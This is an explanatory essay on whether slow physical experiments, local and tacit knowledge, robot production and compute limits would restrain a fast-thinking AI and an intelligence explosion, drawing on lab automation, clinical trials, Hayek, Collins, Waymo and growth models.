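A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson's (2026) *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. When a rack jams at night, the robots often can't reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the jam remotely. People still decide what to investigate and verify the results.

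张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports on a Google laboratory agent that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. The agent appeared to have found a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin, but its next experiment, a comparison with control samples, showed that the molecule didn't recognise it. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, thinking harder about the first result might only have produced better explanations for a false success.

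The newest systems can do a wider range of work. An autonomous laboratory described in StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) searched billions of possible recipes for light-emitting crystals in half a day, which was possible only because it didn't have to try most of them. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes requests in ordinary language and coordinates more than twenty types of instrument. It used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read them back without error (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*).

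AutoDNA also completed groups of procedures 3.2 times faster by running them in parallel, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). That gain came from better scheduling, not faster reactions. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared its ingredients and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations involved no living cells or animals.

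Living cells are the harder case, and the one Kelly had in mind. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes experiments on baker's yeast and learns from the results. Yeast can divide about every 90 minutes, while many human cells take about a day, so yeast is among the fastest organisms a robot could use to learn about cells like ours.

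### Trials that nobody can rush

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design and most of a year to test. The design was quick partly because earlier research on a related virus had shown how to hold the key protein in the right shape. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March 2020. In July the company began a trial with about 30,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. By mid-November, 95 participants had caught Covid, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccinated group.

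With twice as many volunteers, the trial would have produced the same number of infections in roughly half the time. But the two injections were four weeks apart, and the researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so even a trial of a million people could not have begun to measure full protection until six weeks after the first injection. Regulators also wanted researchers to follow at least half the volunteers for two months after the second injection, to check for side effects. Nobody could learn in 2020 whether the protection would last two years.

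People did save time in other ways. The American government used Yudkowsky and Soares's sixth method on a large budget, paying for several vaccines and for factories to start making doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. A quicker test was also possible in principle. In 2021 British researchers deliberately gave the virus to 36 healthy young volunteers. A vaccine trial of this kind could have produced results within weeks, but it would have put volunteers at risk when doctors had few good treatments, and the results might not have applied to older people.

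Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good test of what AI adds to ordinary drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. It took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate, which was ready for safety studies in early 2021. The company made and tested about 80 molecules, while a conventional project might need hundreds or thousands. If the middle version of the fast-thinker argument is right, we should expect savings like this.

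The trials have taken much longer. In a study of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than twenty patients, so part of the difference could have been luck. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators usually require before approval (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

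The whole process, from choosing the target to approval, would take about ten and a half years, of which the AI-assisted design took one and a half. By Amdahl's law, designing the same drug instantly would make the whole process only about 1.2 times faster. A much better drug could save more time, as Amodei argued, but lung scarring develops slowly, and large trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year.

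### Building more laboratories and robots

If experiments can't go faster, an AI might pay for many more of them. Anissimov compares this to the Second World War, when governments gave researchers more money, more colleagues and stronger reasons to work hard. He lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. The comparison slightly overstates the war's effect, since engineers had demonstrated radar by 1935 and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began. The war sped up development more clearly than invention. American production of military aircraft, for example, grew about sixteenfold from 1940 to 1944.

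*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI did this for the whole physical economy. At first, AI would direct human workers. By the essay's estimates, this could about double each worker's output, better-run organisations could triple output, and people moving into manual work could double it again, for a roughly tenfold rise in physical output. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robots. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, add a later stage in which machines build things atom by atom.

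*The industrial explosion* predicts that all this will start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. Physical work is harder to automate than thinking, and building a robot takes longer than improving a program. The underlying technology also improves more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, but the essay's estimate for robots is a doubling time of one to four years.

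Estimates of how fast robots could multiply range widely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from American industrial statistics that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* explains that the method uses what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast the economy could copy itself if labour were free. Binder thinks the result holds even under heavy regulation and doesn't think scarce raw materials would stop the growth. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for eventual doubling times of about a week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

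Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, so physics allows rapid copying. But they do this only when surrounded by ready-to-use food, and a robot factory needs refined metals, chips and motors.

According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot output doubles about every three years on average, and it can't rise far above this trend until companies build new factories. For humanoid robots, the tightest limit is the supply of high-precision gearboxes, which is enough for about 500,000 robots a year, or 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects suppliers to increase the supply as demand grows.

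These figures suggest that the first few doublings will be slow. They are consistent with Binder's, which describe an economy where robots can already do every job. Ten doublings, enough to multiply output by about a thousand, would take 30 years at the current pace, ten years at Binder's and ten weeks at the fastest rate under discussion.

Better thinking would help here too, but perhaps only once. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the number of products ever made doubles. If an AI learned ten times as much as people do from every robot it built, it would get as much experience from a billion robots as people would from ten billion, putting it a little over three doublings ahead. Unless it kept getting better at learning, its costs would then fall by the same percentage per doubling as before.

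More laboratories would also shorten some kinds of research much more than others. The chemist with 31 test stations needed two weeks to find the right dose. Expanding to 1,023 stations would take just over five doublings, or about five years at Binder's rate, and would cut the search to one week. They would be more useful for running 33 such searches at once, though each would still take two weeks.

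## Can local and hands-on knowledge be learned without being there?

More laboratories and robots would help an AI learn facts that hold everywhere, such as which dose of a drug works. But much of what people need to know to get things done concerns only one factory, street or customer, or is a skill that nobody has written down. Someone in the right place can often pick up such knowledge quickly, as with the bend in Salvatier's board. The question is how a fast-thinking AI would get to the right place, or whether it could manage without going.

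### Hayek and the half-empty ship

The classic account of local knowledge comes from an argument about central planning, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to work out the best use of every resource. If one did, planners would be right to treat the economy as a calculation, because the problem would be one of pure logic. Besides the general rules of science, people rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of surplus stock that would cover a shortage. Such facts are easy to understand, but a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty has to know which ships have room today.

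Hayek argued that statistics can't replace local knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make many of the decisions, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everywhere else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

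A planner who thought a million times faster would finish the calculation sooner but would still lack the facts. But Hayek was arguing against planning from a single centre, and an AI doesn't have to be one. A company could run a copy of the AI in every warehouse, and the copies could send one another far more detail than a price contains. Hayek's solution, leaving decisions to whoever is on the spot, would work for these copies too, provided people give them access and tell them what is going on.

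### Polanyi, Collins and the laser

Local facts are usually easy to state once someone has noticed them. Tacit knowledge, like a carpenter's way of starting a screw, is harder to pass on because "we can know more than we can tell", as Michael Polanyi put it in 1966.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked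 at one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. A heavy capacitor supplies the laser's electrical pulse. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, but people who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The pulse has to end before an arc can form in the gas, and a long lead has too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current and so lengthens the pulse. If the lead accounts for most of the inductance, making it ten times as long makes the pulse roughly three times as long.

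Physicists in 1970 understood inductance. A better thinker who wondered about the length of the lead could have worked out the answer from a textbook, so this failure doesn't show that the knowledge couldn't have been derived from theory. But many details might have mattered, and nothing in the diagram indicated that the length of the lead did.

Theory could also be misleading. One laboratory with a working laser gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult. But a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that conversations between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

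Not all the missing knowledge was tacit. Some scientists kept details from competitors, and Collins thought the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first to check the measurements.

In a second case, personal contact ended a delay of about twenty years. A team in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, which would make sapphire a good material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Several Western groups tried and failed to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from one of the Russians. They mainly learned patience. They had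 been inclined to accept a figure when several runs agreed on it, but the Russian would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He also did the exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours the group had been spending on pumping out the air.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists on such visits. A machine would need something different to get each of them:

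| What the expert knows | Example | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Details kept secret or left out for lack of space | The vacuum used in trial runs | Access to the people or their records |
| Details the expert doesn't realise the learner needs | How short to make the crystal's suspension | A chance to compare both at work |
| Things that are easier to show than describe | How a part should look when it is in place | Pictures or video |
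| Habits whose importance nobody has noticed | A violin maker's varnish | Records of many attempts, good and bad |
| Abilities nobody can explain | Speaking one's own language correctly | A very large number of examples |

The last row gives the most reason to think an AI could learn this kind of knowledge without being there. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and Collins thought people could acquire such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write grammatically from text, without anyone giving them the rules. They needed far more examples than any child hears, but those examples already existed, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what experimenters do with their hands.

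### Learning a skill from its records

An AI can sometimes work out tacit knowledge that experts can't explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a set of 320 short exchanges in which a pupil made a mistake, along with the replies that a novice tutor and an expert teacher had written. The model turned these into a list of steps for replying well. An earlier research team had produced a similar guide by interviewing expert tutors.

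Cho and colleagues then randomly assigned people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to different guides, or to none, and analysed the replies of 456 of them. On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts. A guide that the model wrote without access to the exchanges did no better than the guide from the interviews, so the improvement came from the records of what experts did.

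The benefit was mostly that the replies were more caring. The model's guide was not clearly better than the experts' at making them more useful. Language models also did the main scoring, and they may favour wording that a language model recommends. Tutoring by text is also an unusually easy case, because the written exchange records nearly everything the tutor does, whereas a transcript of the Glasgow experiments would have left out most of what mattered.

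### The case that knowledge keeps AI within bounds

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses Hayek's argument to dispute the idea that one AI could take over the world. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), he points out that a company can switch computing power from one task to another, but can't do this with knowledge. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee expects rocket companies to make, or help make, the best AI for designing rockets because they know the most about rockets, and he expects chip companies to do the same for chips. The result would be many AIs with different strengths, none of them best at everything.

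The first step is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for published knowledge. Human experts specialise partly because life is too short to master both subjects, whereas a single model can be trained on everything ever published on each. Lee also suspected that on many tasks AI would level off at around human performance, once it reached the limits of what people know. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices using AI beat both novices with only the internet and experts. Lee's argument is much stronger for knowledge he describes as locked up in people's heads and private databases. A rocket company's reports on its failed engines, for example, are valuable to its rivals, so it won't share them however capable someone else's AI is.

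In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson made the related argument that most of a mind's ability comes from a great many small pieces of content, such as facts, habits and methods, and comparatively little from its overall design. If so, an AI project can't race ahead of everyone by finding one brilliant design. It has to gather the pieces, and its competitors can gather or buy them too.

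In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that gathering local and hands-on knowledge could take decades. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so AI developers have to put a system to work, see where it fails and improve it. Where mistakes are dangerous, they can expand the system's role only as evidence builds that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to repeat this process in each industry, and perhaps in each organisation for complicated tasks, partly because organisations don't want to share sensitive data.

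François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always tied to a body, an upbringing and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Clever people ten thousand years ago had no books or schools, and accomplished far less than clever people do now. Chollet concluded that people's surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do, so a better brain alone would not cause an intelligence explosion.

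### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He agrees that every thinker needs some experience of its situation, but denies that it needs a lot. He argues that if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the need to learn would hardly matter.

He illustrates this with a biased coin. Suppose that one predictor already knows that the coin lands heads 73% of the time. Another knows nothing about it and uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives

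probability of heads next = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before the first flip, the newcomer puts the chance of heads at 1/2. After 146 heads and 54 tails, the estimate is 147/202, or about 73%, so two hundred flips are enough for the newcomer to catch up with the specialist. The newcomer could have learned any other coin just as well. MIRI argues that human intelligence is general in this sense, and that this is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. It also argues that a machine's intelligence could be more general still.

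The reply's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017. Human masters build on centuries of recorded games, but the program started with only the rules and surpassed every human master after three days of playing against itself. This is good evidence against Hanson's view, at least for Go, because one fairly simple design replaced a huge store of human knowledge about the game.

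AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weak evidence that a machine would need little experience, because it played 4.9 million games in that time. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The program learned quickly because a computer can play Go very fast and because the simulated game is exactly the same as the real one. Nobody can run millions of perfect copies of a particular hospital or building site overnight.

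Yudkowsky also points out that people, unlike programs, can't copy what they know. Much human specialisation may therefore result from how slowly people teach one another.

### Novices in the laboratory

Randomised trials can measure how far an AI's written advice makes up for missing hands-on skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had leading AI models. Nobody taught either group how to use the equipment.

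Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and got further before failing. In the clearest case, 69% of the AI group completed a task, compared with 55% of the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

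Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This probably would not have surprised Collins, because a video can show what is hard to put into words.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks from one task and found that the novices had often been given wrong advice, so clumsiness doesn't explain all of their failures. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have made the right choices at the planning stage, which needed only a computer, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, which raises the rate to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, but 17 of those 29 people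 had failed even with a workable plan.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports more favourable results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes studies in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult biology procedure. According to Transformer, the institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models give more help than experts with PhDs when an experiment goes wrong. Some of the difference from the eight-week trial may come from what the researchers measured, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out.

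Better models would have closed part of the gap in these trials without access to a laboratory. Judging what a particular laboratory should do next may be harder for them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the private records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to the point of a decision, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. As with the laser's lead, the difficulty was in noticing what mattered. The low scores may exaggerate the problem, because *LabBench* based its criteria on what the laboratory actually decided, and a different choice might have been equally good.

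Everyday laboratory records are also messier than published ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test built on raw results from routine laboratory work, because tests based on published charts and images may miss the ambiguity that researchers deal with every day. In a survey of how scientists work, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

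### Waymo and the closed freeway

Driverless cars have had to handle local detail on a larger scale than any laboratory AI. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

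Knowing about a freeway closure is an example of the knowledge of time and place that Hayek described. The closure may not be on any map and may be gone by morning. A human driver who sees patrol cars blocking the lanes understands at once that someone wants the traffic to stop, even if they have never seen that exact arrangement. The incident also shows a disadvantage of copies. Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a single blind spot can send several of them into the same closure.

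Yet the cars are much safer than human drivers when judged by injury crashes. Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Most serious crashes have ordinary causes, such as speeding, drinking or looking away, and a machine can avoid those without understanding every strange situation. So an AI can outperform people on average and still fail at something any of them would get right.

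Whether such failures matter depends on how much harm one mistake can do. A self-driving car that can't interpret the road ahead can usually stop, but an AI running a chemical plant or a military campaign may not have a safe way to pause.

### What one copy learns, all can know

The strongest reply to Hayek, Lee and Chollet is that an AI in wide use meets far more particular situations than any person could. An American driver covers about 13,000 miles a year, so would meet an event that happens once in ten million miles about once in 770 years. A fleet that drives 270 million miles would meet it about 27 times. If every car learns from each occasion, a new car starts with more experience of rare events than any taxi driver.

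Shared experience helps less with facts that differ from place to place. Suppose ovens run 10 degrees hotter than their dials indicate on average, but individual ovens typically differ from this average by 8 degrees. An AI that has used a million ovens knows the average almost exactly, but its guess about a new oven is still typically off by 8 degrees. One reading from a thermometer accurate to about 2 degrees cuts the error to 1.9 degrees. A beginner with the same thermometer would be off by about 2 degrees, so once the oven has been measured, experience with other ovens adds almost nothing. Shared experience helps most where events are rare or local measurements are expensive, and where places are similar.

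The AI also needs access to local knowledge. Hayek's shipper profits from knowing which ship has room, so he has no reason to tell a competitor's software. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised business customers that they would not train on those customers' data by default. So even if thousands of companies share local knowledge with a model, its developer may not be able to train on it. Lee adds that armies and weapons makers are unlikely to share what they know with an AI that has escaped human control.

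Someone or something also has to record the work. Office work, programming and tutoring by text leave detailed records almost automatically, but plumbing and nursing leave very few. Cameras would miss much of what a plumber feels through a wrench. Robots that do the work would record their own movements and forces, which is a reason to expect this gap to shrink as robots spread.

One way around the problem is to make the work depend less on local skill. Collins observed that difficult experiments become routine when someone packages them as ready-made equipment, and by the early 1970s two Canadian firms were selling TEA lasers. When Lee raised the need for trial and error, Bostrom similarly suggested, as quoted in Understanding AI, that a smarter designer would choose structures that fit together like Lego and so need less careful measurement. This can work very well, but the firms selling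 lasers relied on people who had already learned by trial and error how to build one.

Finally, the AI has to keep learning after its release. Most language models in use in 2026 don't change their internal settings as they work. They can read a company's files and keep notes, which works well for the local facts Hayek described, such as which supplier always delivers late. Notes work much less well for skills, for the same reason that articles were not enough for the laser builders. To give every copy a new skill, developers usually have to collect examples and train the model again.

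They can do this very quickly when the right feedback is available. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it improved the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model on which suggestions people accepted, and released new versions several times a day. Programmers made each choice in a moment, and Cursor immediately had a record it could use. A hospital that tries a new way of preventing falls, by contrast, may wait months to find out whether it works, and may then be unable to share its patients' records with the developer.

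## Does AI research itself wait on slow experiments?

Cursor could retrain its model several times a day because every programmer's choice reached the company immediately. Much AI research has a similar advantage, since its subject is software and its experiments run on computers. That makes it a promising case for the weak version of the fast-thinker argument, in which fast thinking wins wherever feedback is digital. An intelligence explosion needs only AI research to speed up. Machines could become much better thinkers while biology and fusion research continued at their old pace, and then turn to those fields.

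Kelly expected experiments to slow this route too, because inventing a new kind of mind takes trial and error. AI researchers run many experiments, but some take minutes and others take months. How much these experiments slow AI research depends on how much progress relies on the long ones and on having enough chips to run them all.

### The software loop

Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and training, without new hardware. AI systems add to the research workforce, by helping people or by working alone. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add still more research labour. Each round can be quick, because a company can put a better system to work on research almost as soon as it has one. Better chips usually take years, because new factories have to be built first.

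Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

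Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the loop:

1. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
2. Experiments need computing power, or compute, and training needs data.
3. Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
4. Some processes, such as training a large model, take a long time.

GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, but there is little direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks, and nobody knows which ones will stay difficult. Data may be less of an obstacle in AI research than elsewhere. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, but in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI agents can likewise change a training method,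 run it and see whether the result improves.

### How r measures diminishing returns

The returns to research effort, *r*, indicate whether AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. If research labour keeps doubling at a steady rate, software quality doubles *r* times for each doubling of labour.

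Once AI does all the research, better software also adds labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time it now takes for better software to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

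| Doublings of software quality | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 17 | 11 |

The pace therefore passes ten times its starting level within about a year and a half. A year's progress at the old rate would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. If the doublings continued this way, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so the formula must fail at some point.

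The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% ranges include values below 1, and one goes as low as 0.38. The past data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and counting those would raise *r*.

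The eighteen-month figure depends on λ as well as on *r*. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, reaching a tenfold pace would take nearly two years. The conclusion still holds, but the timing is only a rough estimate.

### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

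An AI researcher often tests an idea by training a model with one thing changed and seeing whether it does better. This takes chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays roughly the same. If millions of AI researchers had to share them, most would spend their time waiting for a turn. They could make up for this only if careful thought could replace some of the experiments.

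In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute labor for compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount used to train models. From these they estimated σ, the measure of substitution that Jones and Tonetti applied to the whole economy. If σ is 2, companies use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

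If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, and a software intelligence explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

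They modelled experiments in two ways. Their compute model counts the total compute available for research, whatever the size of each experiment. It gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes. In their frontier-experiments model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

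The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. A fixed amount of compute now costs a tenth as much, but an experiment at the scale of the largest models costs ten times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, then under the compute model it is switching to something that has become cheaper, whereas under the frontier-experiments model it is paying more for something its researchers can't replace.

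Neither estimate is solid enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, which could make the frontier-experiments result badly wrong. The compute model's result is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered its σ to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

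More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem in the frontier-experiments model, because companies use the compute they save to train larger models, and the experiments then have to grow as well. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work in a model a thousand times larger, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-sized test would need. A better thinker that could predict results in a model a million times larger could run a thousand times as many again on the same chips. This is the middle version of the fast-thinker argument, applied to a data centre instead of a laboratory.

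Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but this can mislead them. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of compute but relatively small ones with little. Someone who tested it only on tiny models might have thought it hardly worth adopting.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could overcome by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with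 the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which would make experiments more important. The sample wasn't random, since 182 people received invitations and only 25 were interviewed.

### Training runs and Ord's theorem

Even with unlimited chips, some AI experiments take a long time. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. In their calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about 16 days, much less time than it takes to train one such model.

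If each doubling required a new three-month training run, the pace could never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, and nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. But one run could bring more than one doubling, because a larger research workforce could prepare many improvements during one run and put them all into the next. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much these methods can achieve.

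Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level by a fixed date. This happens if and only if capability keeps growing without limit from one generation to the next and the generation times add up to a finite total.

Generation times can shrink toward zero without shrinking fast enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. If the first generation takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, never exceeds one year, so infinitely many generations fit into that year. Solomonoff's speed explosion follows this pattern. If the generations instead take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, their times also approach zero, but the total grows without limit, because ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the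 next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

| Generations completed | Years taken if each takes half as long as the last | Years taken if generation *n* takes 1/*n* years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | just under 1 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 1 | 14.4 |

With the 1/*n* pattern, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite time, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation adds. If the total time for all generations is finite, even small, shrinking gains are enough to make capability infinite by some date, as long as the gains add up without limit.

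Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Improving the software tools around a model might take seconds, but designing a better main training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, so he expects them to run out soon unless the slower parts change too.

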